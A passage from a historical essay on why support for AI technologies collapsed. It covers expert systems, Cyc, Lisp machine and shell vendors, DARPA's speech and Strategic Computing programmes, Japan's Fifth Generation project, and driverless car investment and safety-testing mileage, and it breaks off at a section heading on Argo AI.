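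Often no single expert had all the knowledge a system needed. When Xerox built Pride, a program to help design the paper-handling parts of copiers, its developers found that the knowledge was spread among many engineers specializing in different mechanisms. Some could produce plausible designs but could not analyse whether the designs would work. Bobrow and colleagues report that the first prototype took about a year and that in 1986 Pride still covered only some of the copier technologies in use. Its developers expected that some knowledge would always be missing, so they designed it to assist engineers instead of replacing them.

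Researchers added a second program, TEIRESIAS, to explain MYCIN's conclusions and help doctors amend the rules behind a wrong one, according to *Advanced Information Systems*. But a doctor still had to notice the mistake and know the right answer. Software Memories attributes the industry's failure partly to the assumption that experts already had the necessary rules in their heads, and partly to the systems' inability to benefit from data. Some tools could derive rules from examples, but D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins warned that people should always check the results.

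An expert system could not learn from being corrected, as a new clerk usually does. It would repeat a mistake until someone edited its rules, so a company needed a person who understood those rules for as long as it used the system. A program that could learn reliably from new cases would have depended less on keeping its developers. In that sense, a capability limit helped create the staffing problem that Gill classed as managerial.

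The inability to learn can't be the whole explanation, because payroll programs don't learn either, and companies have kept some of them running for decades. But a company has to run its payroll, so it will pay for the maintenance. If an advisory program became troublesome, staff could usually go back to asking the expert. The DuPont study is also some evidence against limited capability as the main cause, because it found no support for the idea that a problem's difficulty affected whether a system succeeded. But developers at DuPont presumably avoided problems they thought rules could not handle, which would hide much of the effect.

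Gill's causes explain fairly well why companies gave up narrow systems that worked. The problems raised by critics of rule-based programming, brittleness and the difficulty of acquiring knowledge, better explain why so few of those systems grew into larger ones that would have been worth a permanent team.

### Cyc

In the Cyc project, Doug Lenat tried to fix the brittleness of expert systems by adding everyday knowledge. With enough of it, a car program would have included facts such as what a spark plug does.

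Lenat also planned to escape the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. After people had entered knowledge by hand for an estimated 2,000 person-years, Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

Cyc began in 1983 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of American companies. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that MCC gave Lenat over $500 million and a staff of 400 researchers. Those figures are hard to believe for Cyc alone, because 400 people working until the project left MCC in 1994 would have put in about 4,400 person-years, more than twice what Lenat thought the job needed. The figures are more likely totals for all of MCC, which had several other research programmes. If so, Cyc was a much smaller project than Haigh suggests, and its results are weaker evidence of what $500 million could buy.

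After decades of work, Cyc still cannot learn everything else by reading. The companies that owned narrow expert systems never got the general common-sense knowledge that might have saved them.

Cyc's disappointments came too late to explain why companies abandoned their expert systems. MCC was still supporting the project in 1992, when most of the systems in Gill's survey had already gone out of use. When MCC began to break up in 1994, Cyc moved to a private company, which has continued to develop and license it.

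## The collapse of Lisp machine makers and expert system vendors

Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), which made computers for AI programmers, filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. Most of the early expert systems that Gill traced went out of use between then and 1992, so their abandonment can hardly explain why the first vendors failed.

LMI and its larger rival, Symbolics, grew out of MIT's AI laboratory in 1980. Texas Instruments (TI) and Xerox later sold Lisp machines too. Other vendors sold expert system shells, which contained the software for applying rules but no rules. Stanford researchers had made an early shell by taking the medical knowledge out of MYCIN. Buyers had to supply their own knowledge, and most needed help from the vendor's consultants. The best-known shell vendors were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group.

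### Why Lisp needed its own computer

Lisp stores both data and programs as lists. Each place in a list needs two memory addresses, one for the item and one for the rest of the list. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues explain in *Symbolics, Inc* that this caused trouble on the PDP-10, which packed both addresses into a single 36-bit word, leaving 18 bits for each. Eighteen bits can address only 262,144 memory locations, which hold a little over a megabyte. A large expert system could need several megabytes.

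Tom Knight, Richard Greenblatt and a colleague designed a machine at MIT in the 1970s to remove this limit. It labelled every piece of data with its type, so the hardware could catch a program that tried to add a number to a list. It also stored programs more compactly. A short program for calculating factorials took 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the new machine. Each programmer also had their own processor instead of sharing one.

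These advantages were real but temporary, because the makers of general-purpose chips could spend more on each new design and eventually catch up.

### Symbolics and LMI

Symbolics' revenue shows when demand for the machines fell.

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
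| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Product sales fell by 45% in two years, while income from services such as training and consulting doubled. Customers would hardly have paid twice as much for help with machines they were giving up on. Most had probably stopped buying new machines but kept using the old ones, which would be surprising if the machines or their programs had proved unreliable.

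The market was also small. About 7,000 Lisp machines existed worldwide by 1988, and the industry analyst Harvey Newquist suspected that the machines outnumbered experienced Lisp programmers. Symbolics' prices had dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, according to Phillips, without bringing in enough new buyers.

Management decisions made the collapse worse. Symbolics signed ten-year office leases in 1986, just before its sales fell, and then struggled to sublet the space. Many customers wanted only its software, but for years they had to buy a machine to get it. The company briefly returned to profit around 1989 but filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

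LMI's failure had less to do with general-purpose computers. It went bankrupt when sales of Lisp machines were near their peak, mainly because other companies made and sold them better. LMI had sold only 23 machines by the end of 1983, each built by hand. TI, which owned a quarter of the company, grew tired of its manufacturing problems, licensed its design and began selling machines at prices LMI could not match. In 1986, when the market was worth about $200 million, Symbolics had 58% of it and LMI 13%.

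TI and Xerox could afford to lose money for longer. But Xerox closed its AI spin-off in 1989, and TI stopped selling Lisp machines in 1991.

### The price of a better machine

Knight told Phillips that in the mid-1980s a Symbolics machine cost about twice as much as a Sun workstation whose specifications looked competitive. He thought programmers got far more done on the Symbolics, though. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics, claimed they were ten times as productive. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he also conceded that a well-written database ran faster on one of DEC's ordinary computers.

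In 1987 a Symbolics machine cost about $40,000. If Knight's ratio still held, a comparable Sun cost about $20,000. Suppose a programmer cost an employer $80,000 a year and used the machine for three years. The extra $20,000 would pay for itself if the Symbolics saved just over 8% of the programmer's time. Even if Noftsker exaggerated greatly, the Symbolics was a sensible purchase for someone writing complicated Lisp programs.

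A Lisp machine was a poor purchase for someone who only ran finished expert systems. A company that wanted to give an expert system to 100 clerks would have paid an extra $2 million for tools the clerks never used. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told Graylin and colleagues that Symbolics was doomed because it ignored customers who only needed to run finished programs.

Sun's machines also fitted better with what companies already owned. Withington, who worked at Symbolics, acknowledges in *The Lisp Machine* that the special machines fell out of favour partly because of the move towards standard computers, and partly because of faster general-purpose chips built around simple instructions.

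### Teknowledge and IntelliCorp

Teknowledge began in 1981 and introduced a $12,000 shell for personal computers in 1984. Its standard demonstration chose a wine to go with a meal. In Software Memories, someone who helped the company raise money recalls suggesting a more serious demonstration and being told that Teknowledge lacked the resources to build one. In the last six months of 1985, half of Teknowledge's sales came from services and only a quarter from software. Investors nevertheless paid 81 times its annualized earnings when it sold shares to the public in March 1986. In 1988 it lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million, and around the end of that year it merged with a maker of manufacturing systems.

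IntelliCorp sold a more powerful shell, KEE, for $60,000. KEE was written in Lisp and at first ran only on Lisp machines. The company later adapted it for Sun workstations and, in 1988, for powerful PCs. IntelliCorp earned almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million in 1989, its last profitable year. In 1990 it began to promote a different product, which confused customers, and many stopped buying. A plan to sell the company for $34 million fell through in 1991 after the buyer reported an unexpected loss.

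Leaving Lisp was not enough to make a shell vendor profitable, so dependence on Lisp machines may not have been the vendors' main problem. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would abandon Lisp for C, a language that ordinary computers ran well, and was the first major shell vendor to do so. Yet it was losing a lot of money in 1988, while IntelliCorp, still selling a Lisp product, made a profit a year later. Two companies are too few to show what the main problem was, and Teknowledge had other troubles, such as incompatible PC and workstation shells and a rival PC shell that sold for $99.

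Early sales had misled both companies about demand. At a meeting of former vendors, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Brad Allen of Inference recalled that his company was taking in $1 million a month soon after it first shipped its product. He came to see this demand as an illusion, because the buyers were early adopters, many spending government money. Once they tried the technology, they decided it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

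Selling to the rest of a company was much harder. Edward Feigenbaum, who co-founded both IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, tried to move IntelliCorp's software from Shell's research group to the department that ran Shell's business computers. The manager there thought he was crazy to suggest putting Lisp on those machines. Such departments worried about any change that might stop a critical system, and they had trouble finding people who knew Lisp.

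Some vendors lost revenue for reasons unrelated to their technology. Applied Expert Systems sold a financial planning program, mostly to the insurer Travelers. When Congress changed the tax law, Travelers stopped creating tax shelters and no longer needed the program. By Phillips's account, the vendor's annual revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million in a day, although the program worked.

### The market in January 1990

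Paul Harmon, who edited a newsletter on expert systems, reported in Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) that users had grown steadily more confident over the previous three years, while several vendors had closed and others had shrunk. Several hundred mid-sized or large systems were in use, along with several thousand smaller ones. Harmon thought the worst had passed for vendors and predicted that the AI winter was over.

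His picture of users is probably too favourable. He spoke to vendors and to selected companies that were using expert systems, so he would have missed most companies that had given them up. But a company could abandon an early system and build a newer one, so his account and Gill's may both be right.

Harmon estimated American tool vendors' income as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Source of income | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 (projected) |
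|---|---|---|---|
| Small PC and Macintosh tools | 11.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized tools | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30.0 |
| Mainframe tools | 11.0 | 22.0 | 40.0 |
| Lisp-based tools | 20.0 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Tools for one kind of problem | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Consulting | 20.3 | 24.2 | 32.6 |
| Total as printed | 87.8 | 104.7 | 131.1 |

These are rough estimates, and they contain errors. The 1990 figures add up to 141.1, not 131.1. For mid-sized tools, the text gives $23.5 million for 1988 and about $30 million for 1989, but the table lists those amounts under 1989 and 1990. The table sets consulting at 30% of product income, whereas the text recommends adding 35–40%. The text's figures would make the 1989 total $117–122 million. Harmon said he did not believe any specific number was correct, and a rival survey by the firm Ovum produced figures about twice as large.

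Even with these errors, the figures show that vendors' income grew in 1989, by 19% according to the table or 27% according to the text. In the table, mainframe tools account for $11 million of the $13 million increase in product income. Companies wanted systems that many employees could use at once, on the computers that already held the companies' data. Many bought one mainframe shell and then PC versions of the same product for their programmers, which hurt vendors whose products ran only on PCs or workstations.

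Investors had not rejected rule-based software altogether by June 1990. That month AICorp, which sold one of the two leading expert system shells for mainframes, raised $21.4 million in a share offering that valued it at $80 million, even though its product used the same general method as the shells of struggling vendors.

So spending on expert system tools had grown by the end of 1989 rather than collapsed, but far more slowly than the industry expected. Sales of expert systems were $74 million in 1985, and a 1986 forecast put them at $800 million by 1990. Even Harmon's own projection, after correcting an error in its addition, was less than a fifth of that. The $4 billion market forecast that Gill mentions was ten times the revenue of the whole AI industry.

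Falling prices cannot explain the gap. Harmon estimated that vendors sold about 4,500 mid-sized tools, 970 Lisp-based tools and 237 mainframe tools in 1989. If each had cost $60,000, as KEE did, they would have brought in about $340 million, or less than $480 million including consulting. Such high prices would also have driven many buyers away.

### Why databases lasted

Oracle and other start-ups built lasting businesses on relational databases, which grew out of work at IBM Research and the University of California, Berkeley. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, argues that expert system vendors failed to do the same because their products required specialists, who were scarce.

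This is persuasive, but databases needed specialists too. Peter Friedland, another founder of IntelliCorp, told the Computer History Museum meeting that a company might spend three or four times the price of a large business software package to install it. Buyers accepted such costs when the software was worth enough to them. Other participants pointed out that databases replaced systems every company already had, while few companies had anything an expert system could directly replace.

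Databases also had a standard language, SQL, so someone who learned it at one company could use it at another, even with a different vendor's product. The same database staff could support payroll, orders and stock. Each expert system shell worked differently, and each new application needed its own knowledge. A company therefore got less use from each specialist it trained. Herb Schorr, formerly of IBM, thought standards would have followed if expert systems had succeeded, so weak demand may partly explain the lack of one.

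### Substitution, upkeep and weak demand

The largest cause of the Lisp machine makers' collapse was customers switching to other kinds of computers. Graylin and colleagues rank competition from Sun above both the saturated market and the end of spending on expert systems for missile defence. That ranking seems right for Symbolics, though its sales would probably have fallen somewhat even without Sun, because so few people programmed in Lisp. LMI was an exception, since it had already lost to other Lisp machine makers.

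Substitution mostly explains which shell vendors lost, since a customer who chose a mainframe shell over KEE still bought a shell. Weak demand was the larger cause, because total sales stayed small when few companies wanted a shell at all. Harmon went further at the 2018 meeting and said there had never been a market. He noted that vendors of PC and mainframe tools, who were not academics, faded at about the same time as the other vendors. Friedland and Doug Lenat disagreed and blamed poor management and tools that were too hard to use.

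The cost of acquiring and maintaining knowledge probably accounts for much of the weak demand. Suppose a company bought the KEE shell for $60,000 and a Symbolics machine for $40,000, then employed one specialist for five years at $100,000 a year, including overheads. The specialist would cost $500,000 of the $600,000 total. If the computer and shell had been free, the company would have saved only a sixth, so cheaper hardware alone could not have created a mass market.

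The work was worthwhile for companies that made the same decision very often, but most companies had few decisions of that kind. American Express used a system from Inference to help decide whether to approve card purchases, and earned an annual return of 45–67% from the productivity savings alone. Feigenbaum put the cost of maintaining DEC's configurator at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. That was enough to buy 45 copies of KEE, but only about a tenth of what the configurator reportedly saved.

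Later sales support this explanation. Several old shell vendors found a market in "business rules", programs that apply a company's written procedures. Harmon recalled that Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on business rules. The software was much the same as before, but the rules already existed in manuals, like the loan regulations behind MATIAS, so nobody had to extract them from an expert.

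Evidence that unreliability caused the collapse is harder to find. Phillips does not list wrong answers among the reasons the vendors failed, though she does list promises that their products could not meet. John Price, formerly of Neuron Data, told her that a really successful AI product had to run on PCs and be maintainable by an ordinary computer department. He said most early vendors struggled with the first requirement and never came close to meeting the second.

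## DARPA's two withdrawals: speech understanding and Strategic Computing

Many of the expert system vendors' first customers were spending government money, and DARPA was the government's main sponsor of AI. In 1976, DARPA stopped funding a speech understanding research programme, although the best system had met its written target. In the late 1980s, it cut the AI projects in Strategic Computing, a much larger programme that had fallen far short of its aims. Missed targets therefore cannot fully explain why DARPA withdrew.

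### Harpy and the target for 1976

In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon worked out what a speech programme could achieve. The initial specification called for a system that could handle a vocabulary of 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973. The group decided that three years was too short, and settled on 1,000 words through a good microphone by 1976. Even then it promised only a moderate chance of success. DARPA paid several organizations, including Carnegie Mellon, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), to build competing systems.

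Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that only Carnegie Mellon's Harpy clearly met the target. Their own system, Hearsay-II, came close.

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many, all cooperative | Three men and two women, 184 sentences |
| Setting | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
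| Tuning | Slight, for each speaker | About 20 training sentences each |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Language | Highly artificial grammar, narrow task | Restricted grammar for finding documents |
| Errors of meaning | Under 10% | 5% |
| Instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | 28 million |

A mistake counted as an error of meaning only if it changed the request the program passed to its database, so mishearing "the" usually did not count.

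The speed target measured the amount of computation, not how long a speaker had to wait, and it assumed a computer that ran 100 million instructions a second. The PDP-10 at Carnegie Mellon ran roughly 350,000, so Harpy needed about 80 seconds for each second of speech. A typical 2.6-second test sentence took about three and a half minutes. Reddy put the cost at $5 a sentence in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Harpy beat the speed target tenfold but was still far too slow and expensive for ordinary use.

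Reddy, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon, said the programme was one of the few in AI to fulfil a five-year prediction on time and within budget. He had an interest in saying so, but the figures support his claim.

### What the restricted grammar did

Harpy's method depended on knowing in advance every sentence a speaker might say. Erman and colleagues illustrate it with a toy grammar that allows only six sentences: "please help me", "please help us", and the four that begin with "please show", followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". After "please", the program has to distinguish only "help" from "show".

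The full system worked in three steps:

1. Before anyone spoke, a program turned the grammar into a network in which each path was a permitted sentence. It replaced each word with its possible pronunciations and adjusted the sounds where words met. For the 1,011-word task this took 13 hours of computing and produced a network of 15,000 points.
2. When someone spoke, Harpy divided the sound into short segments and compared them with the network from left to right.
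3. After each segment it kept the best-matching path and any close rivals, and dropped the rest. It usually had to compare only about 3% of the network.

Harpy's grammar allowed an average of 33 words at each point in a sentence by one count, and 10 by another. If any of the 1,011 words in its vocabulary could follow any other, there would be about 10²¹ possible seven-word sentences. With 33 choices at each point, there are about 43 billion.

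An experiment with Hearsay-II shows how much a restricted grammar helped. With 250 words and a tight grammar, the system misunderstood 2 of 34 sentences. Quadrupling the vocabulary raised that to 4, but loosening the grammar with the original 250 words raised it to 7. The numbers are small, but the other contractors' results also suggest that a restricted grammar helped. BBN's grammar allowed an average of 196 words at each point, and its system misunderstood 56% of sentences. SDC's allowed 105, and its system misunderstood 76%. The contractors used different tasks and speakers, so these figures don't show which had the best method.

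The restriction made Harpy brittle. If someone using the toy grammar had said "show me everything, please", the program would have looked for the closest-sounding of its six sentences. Harpy was also more accurate when tuned to each speaker. Reddy reports that in a separate test on strings of digits, it got 2% of words wrong with this tuning, 7% when it used the same sound patterns for everyone, and 11% over the telephone.

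Reddy thought that better use of memory would let Harpy's design handle much larger languages. Erman and colleagues were less sure, because every new kind of knowledge had to fit into the same network. Harpy's eventual successor at Carnegie Mellon, Sphinx, learned statistical patterns from recorded speech. According to Reddy's *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Sphinx became the first system to accurately recognize continuous speech from any speaker with a large vocabulary, in 1987. Harpy's slowness was an engineering problem that faster computers would solve, but its dependence on familiar speakers and a small set of sentences was closer to a capability limit.

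### Why DARPA did not fund a successor

According to a popular account, DARPA wanted pilots to give commands by voice, felt cheated when it learned that the Carnegie Mellon system understood words only in a particular order, and cancelled a $3-million-a-year contract in 1974. The date must be wrong for the programme as a whole, because DARPA was still supporting it when Harpy was demonstrated in September 1976. DARPA may well have been disappointed, but the researchers had not hidden the restriction, since the 1971 target specified "a highly artificial syntax".

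DARPA let the programme end on schedule and did not fund another five years. By then its director was George Heilmeier, who held the post from 1975 to 1977 and expected every proposal to explain what it was trying to do, who would care if it succeeded, what it would cost and how anyone could check its progress. He also pressed AI researchers for military applications. Harpy's builders could answer the question about progress better than almost anyone in AI, but they had a much weaker answer about who would use a system that took minutes to understand a sentence.

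Heilmeier's demand followed a change in the law. The Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed in 1969 as part of the defence authorization act, barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Congress softened the wording a year later, but DARPA remained under pressure to justify its research. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, dates the rule that DARPA's research must serve military needs to 1973, possibly because that is when researchers felt the effects.

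DARPA began the speech programme in 1971, two years after the amendment, so the rule did not prevent it from funding speech research. By 1976, the agency's managers seem to have been applying the rule more strictly.

Evidence about those managers' motives is mostly recollection. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who said that researchers had promised DARPA too much, delivered less, and then felt obliged to promise even more in the next proposal. Moravec had heard that DARPA meant to teach some of them a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing. This account is second-hand and describes AI laboratories in general. It fits the speech programme badly, because the speech researchers had promised something specific and delivered it.

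Other funders continued to support speech technology. *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977) is the proceedings of a symposium held a year after the programme ended. More than a dozen government agencies were then supporting work on voice systems, and Curran, a Navy commander, said that government and industry spending was rising despite DARPA's departure. He was promoting the technology, but he also noted that money was moving from basic research to development. Companies were designing recognition units for very specific markets, which was a narrower aim than understanding connected speech.

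The main cause was a change in what DARPA wanted. Unreliability contributed little, because Harpy made half the errors the target allowed. Harpy's limited capabilities mattered more. A system that understood pilots' ordinary speech in real time would have satisfied Heilmeier, and DARPA would probably have kept paying for it. But DARPA had known about most of those limits since 1971 and had funded the research anyway.

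DARPA's withdrawal from speech research lasted for much of a decade. The agency was funding the field again by March 1987, when it published papers from one of its twice-yearly workshops on speech recognition (DARPA, 1987).

### Strategic Computing and the bet on hardware

Strategic Computing began in 1983. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured it as a pyramid, with shared chip-making facilities at the base, then chips, new computer designs and AI software, and intelligent machines at the top. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the programme assumed existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved.

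DARPA's planners estimated that a self-driving vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and would have to apply rules at a rate of 7,000 a second. Expert systems of the time averaged about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. A computer 70 to 140 times as fast would have met the speed requirement, but people would still have had to work out which rules to write. Faster hardware would not have stopped a program from mistaking a shadow for the edge of the road.

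The October 1983 plan set spending at $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the total at $1 billion over the ten years to 1993, on top of DARPA's other computer research. That averages $100 million a year, a third less than the plan for 1986. The programme evidently did not keep growing as its founders had hoped, but it did not lose all its money at once.

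DARPA chose three demonstration projects, one to interest each of the main armed services. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists them as robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, and battle management software for the Navy. Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager who helped choose them, considered both what the new technology could probably do and what would intrigue the services, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The projects were therefore partly a way of selling the programme, which made their progress unusually visible.

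### The autonomous land vehicle

DARPA's autonomous vehicle did drive itself, unlike those in Drew McDermott's worst-case scenario of 1984, in which Strategic Computing collapsed because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". Shapiro's *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project* describes a 12-foot-tall robot with eight wheels that had to drive itself from one point to another in the hills outside Denver. In public demonstrations it followed a paved road for up to 4.5 kilometres at up to 10 kilometres an hour.

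The main contractor, Martin Marietta, had to give a demonstration every year and meet speed requirements based loosely on how fast a vehicle would have to go in the field. Carnegie Mellon, which was also working on vehicles for DARPA, had no such requirements. FreakTakes' *An Interview with Chuck Thorpe* explains that Carnegie Mellon's researchers could concentrate on making a vehicle as accurate as possible, even if it moved very slowly. A yearly speed target probably encouraged Martin Marietta to find methods that worked on its own test road, whether or not they would work elsewhere.

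DARPA abruptly ended Martin's role after a successful demonstration in 1987 and a review by a panel of officials and researchers. Haigh says the flagship project ended at the close of that year. DARPA had given up on an early military demonstration but continued to support research into machine vision. Carnegie Mellon took over building test vehicles and combining other groups' work on vision, and its Navlab project became an important foundation for later driverless cars.

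Like Harpy, the land vehicle lost its sponsor soon after passing a test. But Harpy had met its programme's final goal, while the land vehicle was still nowhere near its goal of driving across open country.

### Technical failure, tight budgets and new managers

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. They attribute this largely to a failure to connect the programme's technologies with each other and with their users. Chips had to work in the new computers, AI programs had to run on those computers, and soldiers had to want the result. Some individual technologies succeeded, but they did not combine into the intelligent machines at the top of Kahn's pyramid. DARPA kept the strong parts, dropped the weak ones, and called the new programme high-performance computing.

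The strong parts were mainly parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors and could already help with large numerical problems in science and engineering. The AI projects had promised something harder and achieved less, though Haigh notes that speech recognition progressed well. The hardware improved greatly but most of the AI software remained limited, so the assumption that AI needed only better hardware had failed a fair test.

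Budgets were also tight. Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act in December 1985 to reduce the federal deficit, and the first automatic cuts took 4.9% from defence programmes in March 1986. Haigh counts Reagan-era budget cuts among the reasons DARPA reduced its efforts and expectations. But this pressure applied to DARPA's work on parallel computers as well as AI, so it helps to explain why DARPA had to choose between them but not why it favoured parallel computers.

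The choice depended partly on who made it. Robert Cooper, the director who had persuaded Congress to support the programme, left in July 1985, and Kahn left two months later. DARPA had seven directors, including one acting director, during the programme's ten years, so few of those who later decided its budget had made the original promises.

In November 1987, Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, succeeded the AI researcher Saul Amarel as head of DARPA's computing office. Schwartz was sceptical of AI and cut its funding sharply. He compared DARPA to a surfer who should wait for the next big wave, and he did not think AI was that wave.

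Schwartz's opinions only partly explain DARPA's withdrawal. First, he arrived only weeks before DARPA gave up on the land vehicle, and a panel had reviewed that project, so the decision was probably not his alone. Second, if his opinions had been the only obstacle, AI should have regained its place after he left in September 1989, but the emphasis on parallel computing continued. Steven Squires, who had promoted parallel machines since the programme's early years, replaced him as acting head of the office and ran its successor for computer systems from 1991.

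DARPA gave no clear public reason for withdrawing from Strategic Computing. In a passage that Haigh quotes, Roland and Shiman write that its leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". DARPA commissioned their history but later withdrew its support, and they never got full access to its records. The programme's veterans wanted to talk about technology rather than people or politics. The surviving evidence may therefore understate how much personal disagreements mattered.

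Even so, limited capability looks like the main cause. If the vehicle could have crossed rough country at a useful speed, the Army would have had a strong reason to defend it against Schwartz and the budget cuts. An AI enthusiast in Schwartz's position would probably have kept the projects going longer, but they would still have had little to offer the armed services. Tight budgets and new managers mostly affected when DARPA made the cuts and how deep they were.

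Unreliability is harder to separate from limited capability here, because a vehicle that drives well in one light and badly in another is unreliable by any ordinary standard. But if errors are classified by their remedy, most of the land vehicle's failures on unfamiliar ground were signs of limited capability. Later driverless cars relied heavily on vision systems that learned from examples, rather than on better versions of the vehicle's hand-written methods.

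DARPA continued to fund some AI research. Its battle management work contributed to later planning software, and in the 1991 Gulf War the American military used a DARPA-funded program called DART to schedule the movement of troops and supplies. DARPA officials, who had an obvious interest in a large figure, later claimed that DART's savings had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI. Much of the money that AI lost went to a competing line of research with the same sponsor, as had happened with neural networks in the 1960s.

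### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Fear of Japan had helped start Strategic Computing. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the Fifth Generation project, a plan to develop new computers and AI software for Japanese society in the 1990s. Edward Feigenbaum, who promoted expert systems, warned Americans that the project threatened their economy and called for a national programme in response. Garvey argues that the threat was largely imaginary, because the project was basic research and included no plans for commercial products.

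The project had a ten-year schedule with three phases. Garvey gives its budget as $500 million, and the government had spent more than $400 million when the main work ended in 1992. Researchers built several parallel computers, some with hundreds of processors, that ran programs written as statements in logic. The machines worked, and the project trained many researchers, but it did not produce computers that could converse easily or reason about everyday matters. Few companies adopted the special hardware, partly because ordinary workstations had become so much faster, and the government gave the software away.

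The project never planned any products, so it is unfair to cite their absence as proof of failure, as critics often do. The missing AI abilities are better evidence because they were among the project's original aims.

MITI funded the project for the roughly ten years it had promised, so the project's end was not in itself a funding collapse and does not show when officials lost confidence. Whether they renewed the funding matters more. They supported a small follow-up until 1995, mainly to adapt the software to ordinary computers. Their next large programme, Real World Computing, began in 1992 and put much more emphasis on neural networks and pattern recognition. MITI therefore greatly and lastingly reduced its funding for computers built for logic programming, while continuing to spend heavily on other approaches to AI.

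## Driverless cars: a retreat over rare errors

Investors cut funding for driverless car developers by more than three quarters between 2021 and 2023. By the end of 2024, Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors (GM) had stopped paying for two of the largest developers, Argo AI and Cruise.

The cars could already drive themselves. Cruise's carried passengers around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, far beyond what DARPA's autonomous land vehicle could do in the 1980s. But the developers had little evidence that their cars would cope with situations that arise once in millions of miles. Unreliability is therefore a more plausible main cause here than in any earlier episode, except perhaps machine translation.

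### Investment by year

The venture capital firm F-Prime adds up private investment in driverless car, truck and delivery companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel. The figure for 2020 comes from its *State of Robotics* (2025) and the others from its *State of Robotics* (2026).

| Year | Investment | Waymo's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $8.2 billion | Not given |
| 2021 | $9.7 billion | Not given |
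| 2022 | $4.1 billion | Not given |
| 2023 | $2.2 billion | Not given |
| 2024 | $8.4 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 2025 | $0.9 billion (or $1.3 billion, on another page) | Not given |
| Early 2026 | $16 billion | $16 billion |

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, accounted for most of the recovery. Without Waymo, the 2024 total would have been $2.8 billion. Vidal and Gupta (2026) of S&P Global used a wider count that covers the whole world and includes suppliers of parts and software. They report $10.18 billion for 2025 and $23.26 billion for the first four months of 2026.

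Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, but tight credit doesn't seem to have been the main cause of that year's fall in driverless-vehicle investment, because it should have hurt other robotics companies as much. By F-Prime's earlier count, investment in driverless vehicles fell by 58%, while investment in robots for particular industries, such as logistics and medicine, stayed at $7.0 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the second group includes military robots, whose buyers care less about interest rates. Investment in industry robots fell by about a quarter in 2023, so tight credit probably contributed by then.

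### How many miles it takes

Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,028 people died on the roads, or about one per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive its cars a very long way to show that they are at least that safe.

Suppose a car fails at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without failing is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a company must drive enough miles without a failure that cars failing at rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That takes about 3/*r* miles, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Showing that the rate is below one failure per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a failure.

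In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for the actual American death rate. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the answer as 275 million miles, based on 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Paddock said in a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that the most any developer had driven autonomously at the time was about 1.3 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take almost 14 years to drive 300 million miles.

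A large company can afford the driving. If safety drivers cost $40 an hour and average 25 miles an hour, they would cost $480 million over 300 million miles. Employing thousands of engineers for the years the driving takes costs more. One failure raises the required distance from 300 million miles to about 474 million. Changing the software also makes the earlier miles less informative, because a different version drove them.

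A developer can find out fairly quickly whether its cars injure people less often than human drivers do, but needs far longer to find out about deaths. Road accidents injured 2.29 million people in 2013, or one for every 1.3 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car does better. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. Simulation can help, but engineers can only simulate the strange situations they think of.

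### Argo AI

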